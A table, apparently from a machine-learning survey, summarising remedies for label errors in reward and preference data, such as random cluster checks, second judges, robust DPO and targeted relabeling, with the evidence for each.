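| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence |
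|---|---|---|
| Random checks of cluster members | Membership errors | Follows from probability |
| Splitting mixed clusters | Membership errors | Proof that assumes correct human answers; no reward-model test |
| Second judge | Judgment errors | Follows from probability; much weaker if errors correlate |
| Proof of a label before copying it | Judgment errors | Matched correct labels for three math models |
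| Soft labels near boundaries | Doubtful members | Theory; tests used equal softness for all pairs |
| Weighting by effective sample size | Large clusters outvoting small ones | Theory only |
| Abstaining on doubtful labels | Wrong copied labels | Good results on math problems with three model sizes |
| Forward or backward correction | Random errors at known rates | Gains in several tests; forward correction failed on wrong answer keys |
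| Robust DPO | Random flips at one rate | Mixed results when flips depended on content |
| Separate flip estimate for each pair | Errors that follow measurable features | Large gains in simulations that suited the method |
| Optimal transport | Labels that disagree with similar items | Gains on three datasets with planted errors |
| Cluster-by-cluster label selection | Noise that varies between clusters | Gains on human image labels, mostly with little data |
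| Fresh checks of the policy's outputs | Errors that grow during training | Indirect |
| Targeted relabeling | The most misleading copied labels | Helped two of three math models; random relabeling didn't help |
| Periodic trusted rewards | Errors the policy can exploit | Worked on one arithmetic task, at high cost for severe errors |
| Correlation-aware judge panels | Mistakes that judges share | Mixed; no test in policy training |
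| Verifiers chosen by answer type | Errors tied to the form of an answer | Indirect; small gains from rechecking rejected answers |
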